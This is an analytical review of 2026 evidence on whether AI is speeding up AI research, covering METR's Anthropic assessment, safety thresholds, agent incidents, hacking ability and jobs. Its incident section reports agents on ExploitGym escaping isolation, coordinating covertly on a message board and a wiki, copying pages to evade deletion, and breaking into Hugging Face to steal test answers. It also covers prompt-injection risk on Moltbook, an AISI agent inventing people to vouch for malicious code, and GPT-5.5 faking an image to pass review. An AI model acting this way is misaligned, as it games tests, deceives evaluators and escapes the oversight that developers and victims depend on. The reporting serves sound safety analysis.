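METR also thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025. This is slightly hard to reconcile with the 80 per cent. METR's main analysis has a single slope from October 2025 onwards, so if the other factors have faded, AI's contribution must have grown by about enough to replace them. This may well have happened, since the models improved a great deal over the year. The scores may also be too noisy to show a change of slope within a year.

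The 80 per cent applies to the increase in pace, not to progress as a whole. Anthropic went from 15 points a year to 29, an increase of 14. If AI caused 80 per cent of that, it added about 11 points, and Anthropic would have gained about 18 without it. AI then made progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. The same arithmetic for other values gives:

| Acceleration since October 2025 | AI caused half of it | AI caused 80 per cent of it |
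|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.2 times as fast | 1.3 times as fast |
| 1.9 | 1.3 times as fast | 1.6 times as fast |
| 2.8 | 1.5 times as fast | 2.1 times as fast |

AI doubles the pace of progress only if the calculation uses the top of METR's interval and the higher share. These figures are probably a little low, because AI was already helping Anthropic somewhat during the reference period. Even so, METR's central figures support only the claim that progress has doubled, not that AI has doubled it. Cotra's calculation of a roughly tenfold labour uplift starts from the claim that AI has doubled progress, though Cotra widens the range to allow for other causes.

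### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment. METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. METR states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence it had found most informative. The removed material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

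Anthropic said it had cut confidential details that might help other developers speed up. This reason is plausible, since an account of exactly which methods sped up Anthropic's research would be very useful to its competitors, and people worried about a takeoff have reason to want it kept private. But the same reason could justify cutting almost any informative detail, and Anthropic alone decided what to cut. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

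Outsiders can check part of the argument. They can run public benchmarks on the released models, build their own index and see whether the pace changed. They can try other assumptions about task difficulty. If Anthropic later releases one of its internal models, they can test whether it scores as well as METR's chart implies. They cannot check the 80 per cent figure because, according to Cotra, METR's reasons for it were redacted.

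Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding matters even more for a takeoff than the previous one, but Anthropic redacted the analysis, so readers can't compare it with the theoretical worries about experiment compute. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

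The redacted evidence is no reason to treat the public figure as a lower limit. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that this evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence does. METR does say that it relied on more than benchmarks, but it also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite unsure how to combine it. The redacted evidence probably deserves some weight, because METR saw it and still settled on a figure close to the public one.

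Cotra (2026) argued in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement, because the science is too young and there are no settled methods for an auditor to apply. Six weeks later, Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic assessment, called it the most important update on AI risk in a couple of years, although its main causal claim rests on opaque judgement. The two positions are compatible if one has to act on the best available evidence, but the September argument is a good reason to keep the 80 per cent figure tentative. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full version of the assessment, by subpoena if necessary.

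### The share listing and the question of payment

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that METR's assessment appeared about two weeks before Anthropic planned to go public in mid-November, at a target valuation of $1.4 trillion. Investors may well pay more for a company they believe is on the edge of a takeoff. Salvaggio also calls the assessment "commissioned by Anthropic" and describes METR as having close ties to the industry it monitors.

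METR says it took no payment from Anthropic. It did accept free tokens for Anthropic's models, which it used mostly for data analysis. METR also says on its website that several AI companies have given it access and tokens. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires outside evaluators to hold no equity in the company. Calling the assessment "commissioned" is therefore misleading if it suggests a fee, though METR could not have done the assessment without Anthropic's cooperation.

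METR also faced subtler pressures than money. One member of its team discussed a job with Anthropic during this period and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also admits that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. It controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline individual requests for data.

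None of this is evidence that the result is wrong. METR published the unflattering analyses along with the main one, including the 1.4 and 1.1 figures, and a report written to please investors would be unlikely to include them. The listing is a stronger reason to doubt the figures that Anthropic produced by itself. Tom's Hardware noted that Anthropic published one set of these, unaudited, within days of filing to go public.

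### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic reported in the spring that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code its engineers merged into the company's software. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company's August 2026 risk report called the share a "large majority". This is good evidence that engineers have delegated much of the coding, but poor evidence about how fast they work, because an engineer who used to spend a day writing code may now spend much of that day reviewing it. The share also cannot exceed 100 per cent, so it has little room to rise whether or not research is speeding up.

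In May 2026, Claude succeeded at 76 per cent of the hardest and least-specified coding tasks that Anthropic tracks, up 50 percentage points in six months. Models are therefore improving at some tasks without precise instructions, where one would expect a lasting bottleneck to show. But even a vaguely worded coding task is much easier to judge than a research question, and Anthropic graded the results itself.

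The company also sorts its research tasks by level of automation and charts the share at each level. In September 2026 the share at Level 5, at the automated end of the scale, was still zero. METR similarly found a month later that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon.

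Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolated Anthropic's data. On that trend, Claude would lead internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly come near full automation by the end of that year. Level 5, the highest level, is at zero and has no trend to extend, so the projection assumes that tasks will move into it about as fast as they moved through the lower levels. But progressing from helping with a task to doing it under supervision may be much easier than progressing from supervised work to doing it alone. The chart also doesn't weight tasks by importance, so a company could automate nine tasks in ten and still be held up by the tenth.

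The largest estimates come from employees' own reports. In October, Anthropic's employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them about twelve times faster on average. They answered informal Slack polls by clicking emoji, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. A person can easily count the hours that AI saved on a task and overlook that the task was not worth doing, or that its result then waited a week for a training run.

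METR had criticised Anthropic's surveys before, in a May review of the company's February risk report (METR, 2026). The report had relied on a staff survey to argue that Anthropic's models posed little risk of automating research. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence. It also objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation and had overlooked a large acceleration before that point. METR reported such an acceleration six months later.

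The February survey and the October polls deserve about the same low weight, even though the survey supported a reassuring conclusion and the polls an alarming one. Even if the uplift of 12 were correct, the gain in AI progress would be much smaller. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a more modest example, in which engineers work 1.6 times as fast and overall progress speeds up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.2.

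### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's safety policy, in the version that took effect in July 2026, sets the threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI helped much, and AI is a plausible cause.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. The private version, which METR read, was less definite. It gave a central estimate of just under 2x. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said an overall speedup above 2x seemed plausible. Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97x. METR reasonably suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

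METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low. But it found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold by then. In its share listing documents from the same week, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it.

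The dispute is partly about the first condition. METR's ratio of 1.9 compares the present pace with an average over 19 months that included a slow stretch. The policy instead uses the fastest sustained rate before AI mattered much, which may have been higher than that average. If that rate was 18 points a year, Anthropic would need 36 points a year to meet the condition, and its present pace is 29. But part of METR's reference period came after AI had begun to help, and removing that help would lower the threshold. The policy also counts expected progress, so a company that forecasts 36 points for next year would already meet the condition.

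The second condition is much easier to meet. It requires only that AI be a plausible cause, and METR's tentative 80 per cent is more than enough for that. Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold therefore depends almost entirely on whether one number is above or below 2. METR's range for that number is 1.3 to 3, and no available measurement is precise enough to settle the question. For now the answer depends on who judges, and in August the only judgement available to the public was Anthropic's.

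### OpenAI's "High" rating

OpenAI has also rated one of its models "High" for self-improvement for the first time. Its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, defined this level in April 2025 as helping OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. A higher level, "Critical", requires fully automated AI research. One sign of this would be developing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months.

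Anthropic's threshold concerns how fast models improve, while OpenAI's "High" concerns how much help researchers get, so OpenAI could reach "High" with only a small acceleration. For example, if AI assistants double OpenAI's research labour, and labour and experiment compute matter equally, algorithms improve about 1.4 times as fast. If algorithms account for half of all progress, overall progress is then about 1.2 times as fast. A "High" rating could therefore fit the ordinary-progress view. "Critical" would count against that view, since it corresponds to an acceleration factor of 5.

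With OpenAI's rating, a second leading company has formally stated that its AI does the work of a good engineer, so Anthropic's experience is probably not unique. But OpenAI rated its own model, and no outside assessment like METR's has measured how much OpenAI's progress has sped up.

### Narayanan's chain

In September 2026, two months before METR's findings, Arvind Narayanan set out a chain of steps that begins with delegating tasks to AI and ends with an intelligence explosion. He argued that no step implies the next. Concluding that a takeoff has begun because AI writes most of a company's code skips all the steps in between. METR's findings are more relevant to some steps than to others, so it helps to divide the chain into links that a company could measure.

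Delegating tasks to AI doesn't necessarily make researchers more productive. In METR's early 2025 trial, open-source developers became slower when they handed work to AI. At Anthropic, delegation now seems to raise productivity. Kwa estimated the uplift from coding agents alone at above 2 in every standard model he tried, assuming the extra code is as good and as concise as code used to be. In METR's interviews, the gain comes from people trying ideas they would once have skipped.

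More productive researchers might not produce better models any faster, because their experiments could have to wait for chips, or ten quick experiments could yield nothing worth keeping. METR's assessment is evidence against the spirit of Narayanan's argument, since progress at Anthropic did speed up and AI was probably a large part of the reason. Many forecasters had not expected this so soon. But Narayanan can fairly reply that the link between researchers' productivity and model progress is much looser than enthusiasts assume, since staff feel 12 times faster while the company improves its models about twice as fast.

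The next step in the argument is that faster progress on well-specified tasks leads to faster progress on everything research requires. METR has not measured whether it does. This gap is Salvaggio's main objection to the whole assessment, because companies train their models on problems with checkable answers, and benchmarks then consist of such problems. The two rejected papers in the shadow evaluations support the objection. Anthropic's result on its least-specified coding tasks is evidence against it, but does not outweigh the two papers.

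AI that is better at research might still need people to direct it. The empty Level 5 and METR's finding on autonomous contributions indicate that AI currently needs this direction. The "signs of life" suggest this could change, but they are impressions from interviews, and METR could not publish anything about how strong they were.

Finally, AI that does research on its own won't necessarily make progress explosive. In the growth model, progress fades even under full automation if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough. METR's one doubling can't test whether automating research leads to explosive progress. METR's finding that no bottleneck is apparent for the next year would be relevant, but Anthropic removed that analysis.

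None of this refutes Narayanan's claim that one step does not imply the next, but the claim is weaker than it sounds, because every step could still come true. Someone who accepted the chain in September and gave each of its five links an 80 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before it, would have put the chance of all five at about 33 per cent. If METR's assessment confirms the first two links, that chance rises to 51 per cent. A more sceptical reader, who gave the first two links the same odds but the last three only 50 per cent each, would move from 8 per cent to 12.5. Either reader would then think an intelligence explosion about 1.6 times as likely as before, or somewhat less if they doubt that AI caused the acceleration.

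## Incidents and security failures of deployed agents

Agents' behavior on the open internet is visible to outsiders, unlike the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment. Some people saw several online incidents in 2026 as signs of a takeoff, while others saw them as ordinary security failures. The disagreement began in January with a social network called Moltbook.

### Moltbook and OpenClaw

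Moltbook is a discussion site like Reddit where only AI agents may post, though people can watch. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it in late January 2026. Its agents run on OpenClaw, free software that turns a model such as Claude into a personal assistant. According to Axios' *The autonomous world is arriving. No one is ready*, an OpenClaw agent has full access to its owner's computer, including files, browser, email and stored passwords.

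Five days after Schlicht began work, the site claimed to have 1.5 million agents. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reports that they had posted more than 124,000 times in nearly 15,000 forums. One agent founded a religion called "crustafarianism", and others proposed a private language for agents. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thought the agents were organising themselves and called it the most incredible "takeoff-adjacent" thing he had seen recently. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that no earlier group of agents had combined scale with "the messiness of the real world", and that Moltbook offered a view of the future.

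The security company Wiz then examined the site. In *Hacking Moltbook*, its researchers describe finding within minutes that anyone on the internet could read and change the whole database. The database held the keys to 1.5 million agent accounts, 35,000 email addresses and thousands of private messages. It listed only about 17,000 human owners, one for every 88 agents. Moltbook didn't limit how many agents a person could register or check that an "agent" was an AI. Wiz concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". Platformer adds that the screenshots Karpathy had quoted were fake, and that several popular posts about private communication seem to have been advertisements.

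The figure of 1.5 million registered agents therefore meant very little, since with 124,000 posts, at most about one agent in twelve can have posted anything. But Wiz's conclusion goes a little further than its data, because an agent can have an owner and still write its own posts. Scott Alexander connected his own agent to Moltbook, and it wrote posts much like the others. Platformer reasonably concludes that bots wrote much of the site. Nobody can be sure who wrote any particular post, though, because strangers could rewrite existing posts until Moltbook fixed the database.

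Most security researchers thought the conversations on Moltbook distracted from the real problem. The blogger Simon Willison had warned of a "lethal trifecta", in which an agent has access to private data, reads material from strangers and can send messages out. *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that Moltbook combined all three. A stranger could hide instructions in a post, and an agent that read it might send its owner's data to the stranger. In one test of OpenClaw, such attacks worked 70 per cent of the time, according to Axios. Criminals had also uploaded add-ons for OpenClaw that contained malware. Transformer's *Moltbook isn't an AI zoo. It's an unsecured AI biolab* records that within days Karpathy, too, was calling Moltbook "a dumpster fire".

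The facts support the claim that agents talked to one another in public on a large scale, but not that they were organising themselves towards any goal. Nothing that happened on Moltbook made AI research faster.

### Agents outside their test environments

A few months later, agents did organise themselves. In July 2026 OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well several models could attack software. It had not given the agents internet access or any way to contact agents working on other tasks. They gained both, set up a message board, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to an internal research model about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol. Techzine reports that METR counted about 1,200 agents using the message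 board and about 700 taking part in the attack.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to "an autonomous AI agent system", but Hugging Face did not know whose system it was. The intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models. OpenAI's own alert came three days later.

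The agents were trying to cheat on tasks they couldn't do. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22 per cent), and some of these may have no solution. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many agents already had the answer they needed but carried on for days because they misunderstood how OpenAI would mark it, so the break-in gained them nothing. The agents divided up the work and followed one another's instructions, but they also interfered with one another's work, and some refused to take part because they judged the attack unethical.

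Other OpenAI agents seem to have used a little-visited German wiki in a similar way. Four independent researchers found about 18,000 posts there by agents that were trading answers and ways around their restrictions, according to Xinhua's *Study says OpenAI-linked AI agents used wiki to communicate, collaborate* (2026). Willison dates the first posts to 24 May and counts about 13,000 edits in the week after 16 June. When a volunteer moderator began deleting pages, some agents made backup copies. The researchers could see only what the agents had left on the wiki, so they couldn't tell whether OpenAI was training or testing the agents. Nolan's *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) reports that OpenAI stayed quiet about the activity for weeks. Techzine quotes the company as saying that it had nothing to do with the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue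 AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers found more such sites after the researchers published.

In late July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had an incident during a hacking exercise. It was testing seven models on a simulated network, with internet access and with the developers' misuse filters off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents acted against real people or organisations, 19 times in all. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the worst case, in which an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. The project's human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

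### New capability or poor isolation

OpenAI's first statement, in July, supported the view that these incidents show a new capability. It called the Hugging Face attack "unprecedented" and said it involved "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" (OpenAI, 2026). The models had found previously unknown flaws in software at two companies and combined them over several days without human direction. In earlier attacks, people had used AI for single jobs such as writing code or fraudulent emails, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). AISI similarly called the behaviour in its own tests "possible, sustained, and new".

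Critics replied that the testers' setup had allowed the attacks. AISI had deliberately given hacking agents internet access and turned off the filters, so Willison (2026) found their attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising". In another July incident, the testing company Irregular had told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but had connected them by mistake. The exercise's fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and a model attacked the real one. OpenAI (2026) stresses that the attack required neither a sophisticated escape nor a previously unknown flaw.

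SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* comes closest to combining the two readings of the Hugging Face attack: "The techniques were mundane; the autonomy was not." It also warned readers to treat OpenAI's account as marketing until someone independent confirmed it, because a story about a dangerously capable model also advertises it. That warning was sensible in July but has less force now. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR (2026) states that, apart from the cases marked in its report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the investigators' conclusions. METR could not say the same about Anthropic. The victim had also described the attack before OpenAI knew about it.

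"Mundane" is probably too weak a word for the techniques, given how many previously unknown flaws the agents found. But the two readings are compatible, because one is about the models' abilities and the other is about why they had the chance to use them.

### Three questions for judging an incident

It helps to ask the same questions about every incident:

1. Would an older model with the same permissions have done it?
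2. Would a standard security control have stopped it?
3. Does severity rise with the capability of the model?

The best way to find out whether an older model would have done the same thing is to give it the same task, tools and access. If it does, the incident is evidence about permissions. A standard control is one that a competent security team would already use, such as access rules on a database or limits on which sites a program can reach. If such a control would have prevented the incident, engineers know how to handle the problem, even if the capability behind it is new. Finding out whether stronger models do more damage requires comparing several models in the same setup. If they do, the same carelessness will cause more harm each year.

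An incident that an older model would have caused and a standard control would have stopped has a likelihood ratio close to 1, because many such incidents are likely with either a takeoff or ordinary software progress. A new capability that defeats every standard control would be more worrying, but it would still be only indirect evidence of a takeoff, since an agent can be excellent at breaking into computers and poor at choosing research questions.

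**Moltbook.** Older models had already behaved much like Moltbook's agents. In 2023, researchers at Stanford and Google put 25 agents in a simulated town. Some social behaviour emerged, though the models needed a lot of prompting. Platformer describes a 2024 project in which bots in a group chat tried to stage a revolution, backed out and then tried to cover it up. Moltbook differed mainly in being larger and open to the public.

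A standard control would have prevented the leak, which Wiz traced to one missing setting in the database. Moltbook closed the last hole a little over three hours after Wiz first made contact. Schlicht had said publicly that AI wrote all of the site's code. AI therefore contributed to the failure by letting someone launch a popular site that nobody who understood security had checked. Human programmers make the same mistake, but fewer people could build such a site before AI could write the code.

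Judged by all three questions, Moltbook was an ordinary security failure. Its severity depended mainly on how many people had signed up and how much access they had given their agents, rather than on how capable the agents were. A more capable model might even have made Moltbook safer, if it was better at ignoring instructions hidden in a stranger's post.

**The Hugging Face attack.** An older model probably couldn't have done this. OpenAI traces the motive to an old problem, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well. About ten years ago, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle round hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race. Older systems lacked the ability to break into another company to get a better score. Nobody has published a repeat of the July test with an older model, so the best evidence comes from AISI. It had allowed open internet access in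 its hacking exercise because it judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and it admits that it was slow to reconsider as models improved. It is now checking past tests for similar behaviour that it may have missed.

The agents got out of an isolated environment that OpenAI had tested. OpenAI had not switched on another standard control, the monitoring that it used for most of its internal coding agents. It says that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI said this after studying the attack, when it knew what to look for, so the claim deserves some caution. Still, one of its teams had seen agents using a message board in late May, and nobody senior understood what that meant. OpenAI also found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test when given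 the instructions and software that it uses for ChatGPT.

Severity probably does rise with capability, although the evidence is thin. OpenAI described the internal model that led the attack as more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part. AISI's results allow a comparison within one test:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21 per cent |
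| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3 per cent |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 per cent |

These runs weren't independent. Some agents left notes and accounts that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions came from a single line of activity. If the runs had been independent, chance would be a very unlikely explanation for the difference between Mythos 5 and the five other models. AISI also hasn't named those five models, so readers can't tell whether they are older or weaker. A model's character may matter as much as its ability, since two equally capable models can differ in how readily they do things they shouldn't.

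The Hugging Face attack required a new capability, but OpenAI could probably have stopped it with tools it already had. The attack is some evidence for the takeoff view, because hundreds of agents worked on a difficult project for days and shared the work without a person in charge. In this year's research experiments, by contrast, agents gave up on good ideas after a few hours. The difference may be that an agent can tell immediately whether a break-in has worked.

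OpenAI trains some models to delegate work to other agents, and it thinks the coordination happened because they carried this habit over to tasks where it had not allowed delegation. The wiki and AISI's tests make the coordination harder to dismiss as an accident at one company, because one of AISI's agents, running Anthropic's Mythos 5, also left public messages offering to work with others.

The attack also slowed OpenAI's research. In July the company imposed strict controls on its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity". It then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. A company that wants agents to do its research has to give them computing power, code and some freedom to act, and each of these makes a failure more damaging. If better agents need much tighter isolation and more checking,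 security will become one of the human bottlenecks that the ordinary-progress view predicts.

### Claude Mythos and hacking

People had the same argument about Claude Mythos Preview in the spring, before anyone knew of an attack like the one on Hugging Face. Anthropic announced the model in April and considered it so good at hacking that it gave access only to selected organisations, which used it to secure their own software. A month later, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that the early fears looked exaggerated. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) found that early users still had to direct such models and check their work.

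Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) collects the public evidence. It treats finding a software flaw and developing an exploit, a working way to take advantage of the flaw, as separate skills, and an attacker needs both.

Mythos Preview was clearly much better at developing exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one score, much as it does for its general capability index. On that score, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Some sceptics saw little difference between the two models, but they relied on an early version of Mythos Preview or on benchmarks where both models scored close to the maximum.

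In its own tests, AISI also found that the model was "a step up" in a field that was already improving fast, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI had estimated in November 2025 that hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and by February it had cut its estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat even the faster trend, though AISI couldn't say whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

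There is much less evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws. In May, 21 large organisations recorded serious flaws at about 3.6 times the 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million worth of free use of its models to search for flaws, and an organisation that searched 3.6 times as hard with an older model might have found just as many.

The software library curl provides a better test because its maintainers had already checked the code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. Other users did notice fewer false alarms, which can greatly reduce the time spent checking reports. If each report takes an hour to check, finding a real flaw takes five hours on average when one report in five is real, but only an hour and a quarter when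 four in five are.

An older model could probably have found many of the same flaws, but it could rarely have turned them into working attacks. Both sides in the spring were therefore partly right, depending on whether they meant finding flaws or exploiting them. The jump put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of a steady trend, so ordinary progress would have produced the same ability by about November. The model mainly shortened the time defenders had to prepare.

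Epoch AI expects that if models like Mythos become widely available, organisations will have to do the familiar work of fixing flaws, but much faster, to prevent a large increase in successful attacks. Taking three months to install a security update was already risky before Mythos, and it is riskier now that a model can turn the published flaw into a working attack.

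## Effects on jobs, products and the economy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor look for AI's effects in workplaces before they look at benchmark scores, because they think a technology changes the world only as fast as organisations adopt it. An organisation that takes three months to install a security update will probably take much longer to reorganise its work around AI. They also think each round of use teaches developers what to improve next. Second Thoughts illustrates this with two AI systems. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after about three hours of training, because it could learn by playing against itself. Waymo's self-driving cars have been in development for about twenty years, because engineers had to test each improvement on real roads.

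### The dispute over adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence for slow adoption is a list of about 50 systems that predict how individuals will behave, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend. Most still use decades-old statistical methods. A newer hospital tool for predicting sepsis missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that safety concerns slow adoption wherever mistakes could do serious harm.

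*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, argues that this evidence covers only the most cautious users, while the most aggressive ones determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital needs meetings, a budget and training before it can install a sepsis tool, but a doctor can just open ChatGPT. In one study, 76 per cent of doctors had used it for clinical decisions. In another, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year, even though courts kept catching lawyers who cited cases that AI had made up. The reply also gives the example of the chatbot Grok, which once called itself "MechaHitler" and was offline only briefly before millions of people went back to asking it factual questions.

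These figures count everyone who uses AI, however rarely, so the 76 per cent includes a doctor who consults ChatGPT only once a month. Most of the disagreement is about how much people use it. In August 2024, 40 per cent of US adults used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The researchers estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 per cent, equivalent to saving a quarter of the time in those hours.

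More recent surveys still find this gap. The Federal Reserve (2026) reported in April that about 18 per cent of US firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed executives and found adoption "widespread but shallow", with measured gains smaller than the executives perceived. The AI Futures Project answers that hours are a poor measure of importance, since an official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one sitting. That is a good point about influence and risk, but a few minutes of use won't raise productivity much.

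The evidence so far supports the AI Futures Project's claim that people adopt AI carelessly, and Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that most organisations have changed little. But the AI Futures Project also argues that a takeoff depends on only a few adopters, above all the AI companies. These companies are lightly regulated, know the models better than anyone and can use a new one before its release. Slow adoption in hospitals, for example, won't delay the automation of research at Anthropic.

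### Freelance projects and code that maintainers would accept

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can do a whole piece of paid work, which adoption surveys can't show. It uses 240 projects that freelancers completed in fields such as architecture, animation, data analysis and web apps. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work at least as good.

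In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5 per cent, or six projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives 41.3 per cent, or 99 projects, for Fable 5.2 in November, and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

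Better models explain only part of the rise. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety gave agents a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a generous budget. A second agent, also new, criticised the work and sent it back for revision. The models still mattered a great deal. Fable 5 scored almost twice as high as Opus 4.8 in that round, though it had a budget of $150 per project and Opus 4.8 had $50. Because the score counts only complete successes, steady improvement can also produce a steep rise, as on ARC-AGI-3.

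A rise through this range could matter more to clients than the earlier gains. Suppose a professional charges $600, an AI attempt costs $150, and checking it costs another $50. A client who tries AI first and hires the professional if it fails pays $200 plus the chance of failure times $600. At a success rate of 15.8 per cent that averages $705, so going straight to the professional is cheaper. At 41.3 per cent it averages $552, and trying AI first saves money. At these prices the break-even success rate is one third, so demand could change quite suddenly around that point even if the models improve steadily.

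Clients can't yet rely on another AI to check an AI's work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that agreed with human evaluators on older models, but it passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom design, and only someone who opened the 3D model could see that it was crude and didn't match the picture.

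The index leaves out much of what an employee does. Each client had already decided what they wanted and written it down, and the agent didn't have to negotiate, remember earlier projects or deal with complaints. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. Agents also did no worse on the index's projects that had taken people longer, so forecasters can't use the trend in time horizons to predict which remote jobs AI will be able to do next.

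OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that demand for freelance work was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. Both companies benefit from good news about AI and work, and growth in one category doesn't rule out losses in others. But clients evidently still pay people for projects that involve AI.

FrontierCode 2.0 applies a similar test to software. The coding company Cognition launched it in October 2026 to grade AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainers would merge them into the shared code. This is a stricter standard than passing automatic tests, because a change can work and still be badly organised or hard to maintain. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 per cent, the best result in its comparison.

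At that rate, an agent could save maintainers from writing a lot of code, but they would still have to review every change to find the half worth merging. FrontierCode also covers only the work between deciding what to change and using the result. A high score would show that AI can contribute to a project, but not that the project produces more of what its users want.

### Software engineering as a precedent

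Software is the best place to look for what happens after a model can do the central task of a job. In many teams AI writes nearly all the code, yet the teams still employ engineers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and measured what changed after they started using AI tools. They matched each developer with a similarly active one from a year earlier, since developers in the same month might be using AI without showing it. For developers who had adopted every generation of tool, up to agents that work unattended, output changed as follows:

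| Measure | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Most of the gain disappears between writing the code and releasing the software. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines what AI produces with human effort, such as review. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a very poor replacement for scarce human effort. If the two inputs have equal weight, the output of one stage is

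output = ((X⁻³ + H⁻³) / 2)^(−1/3)

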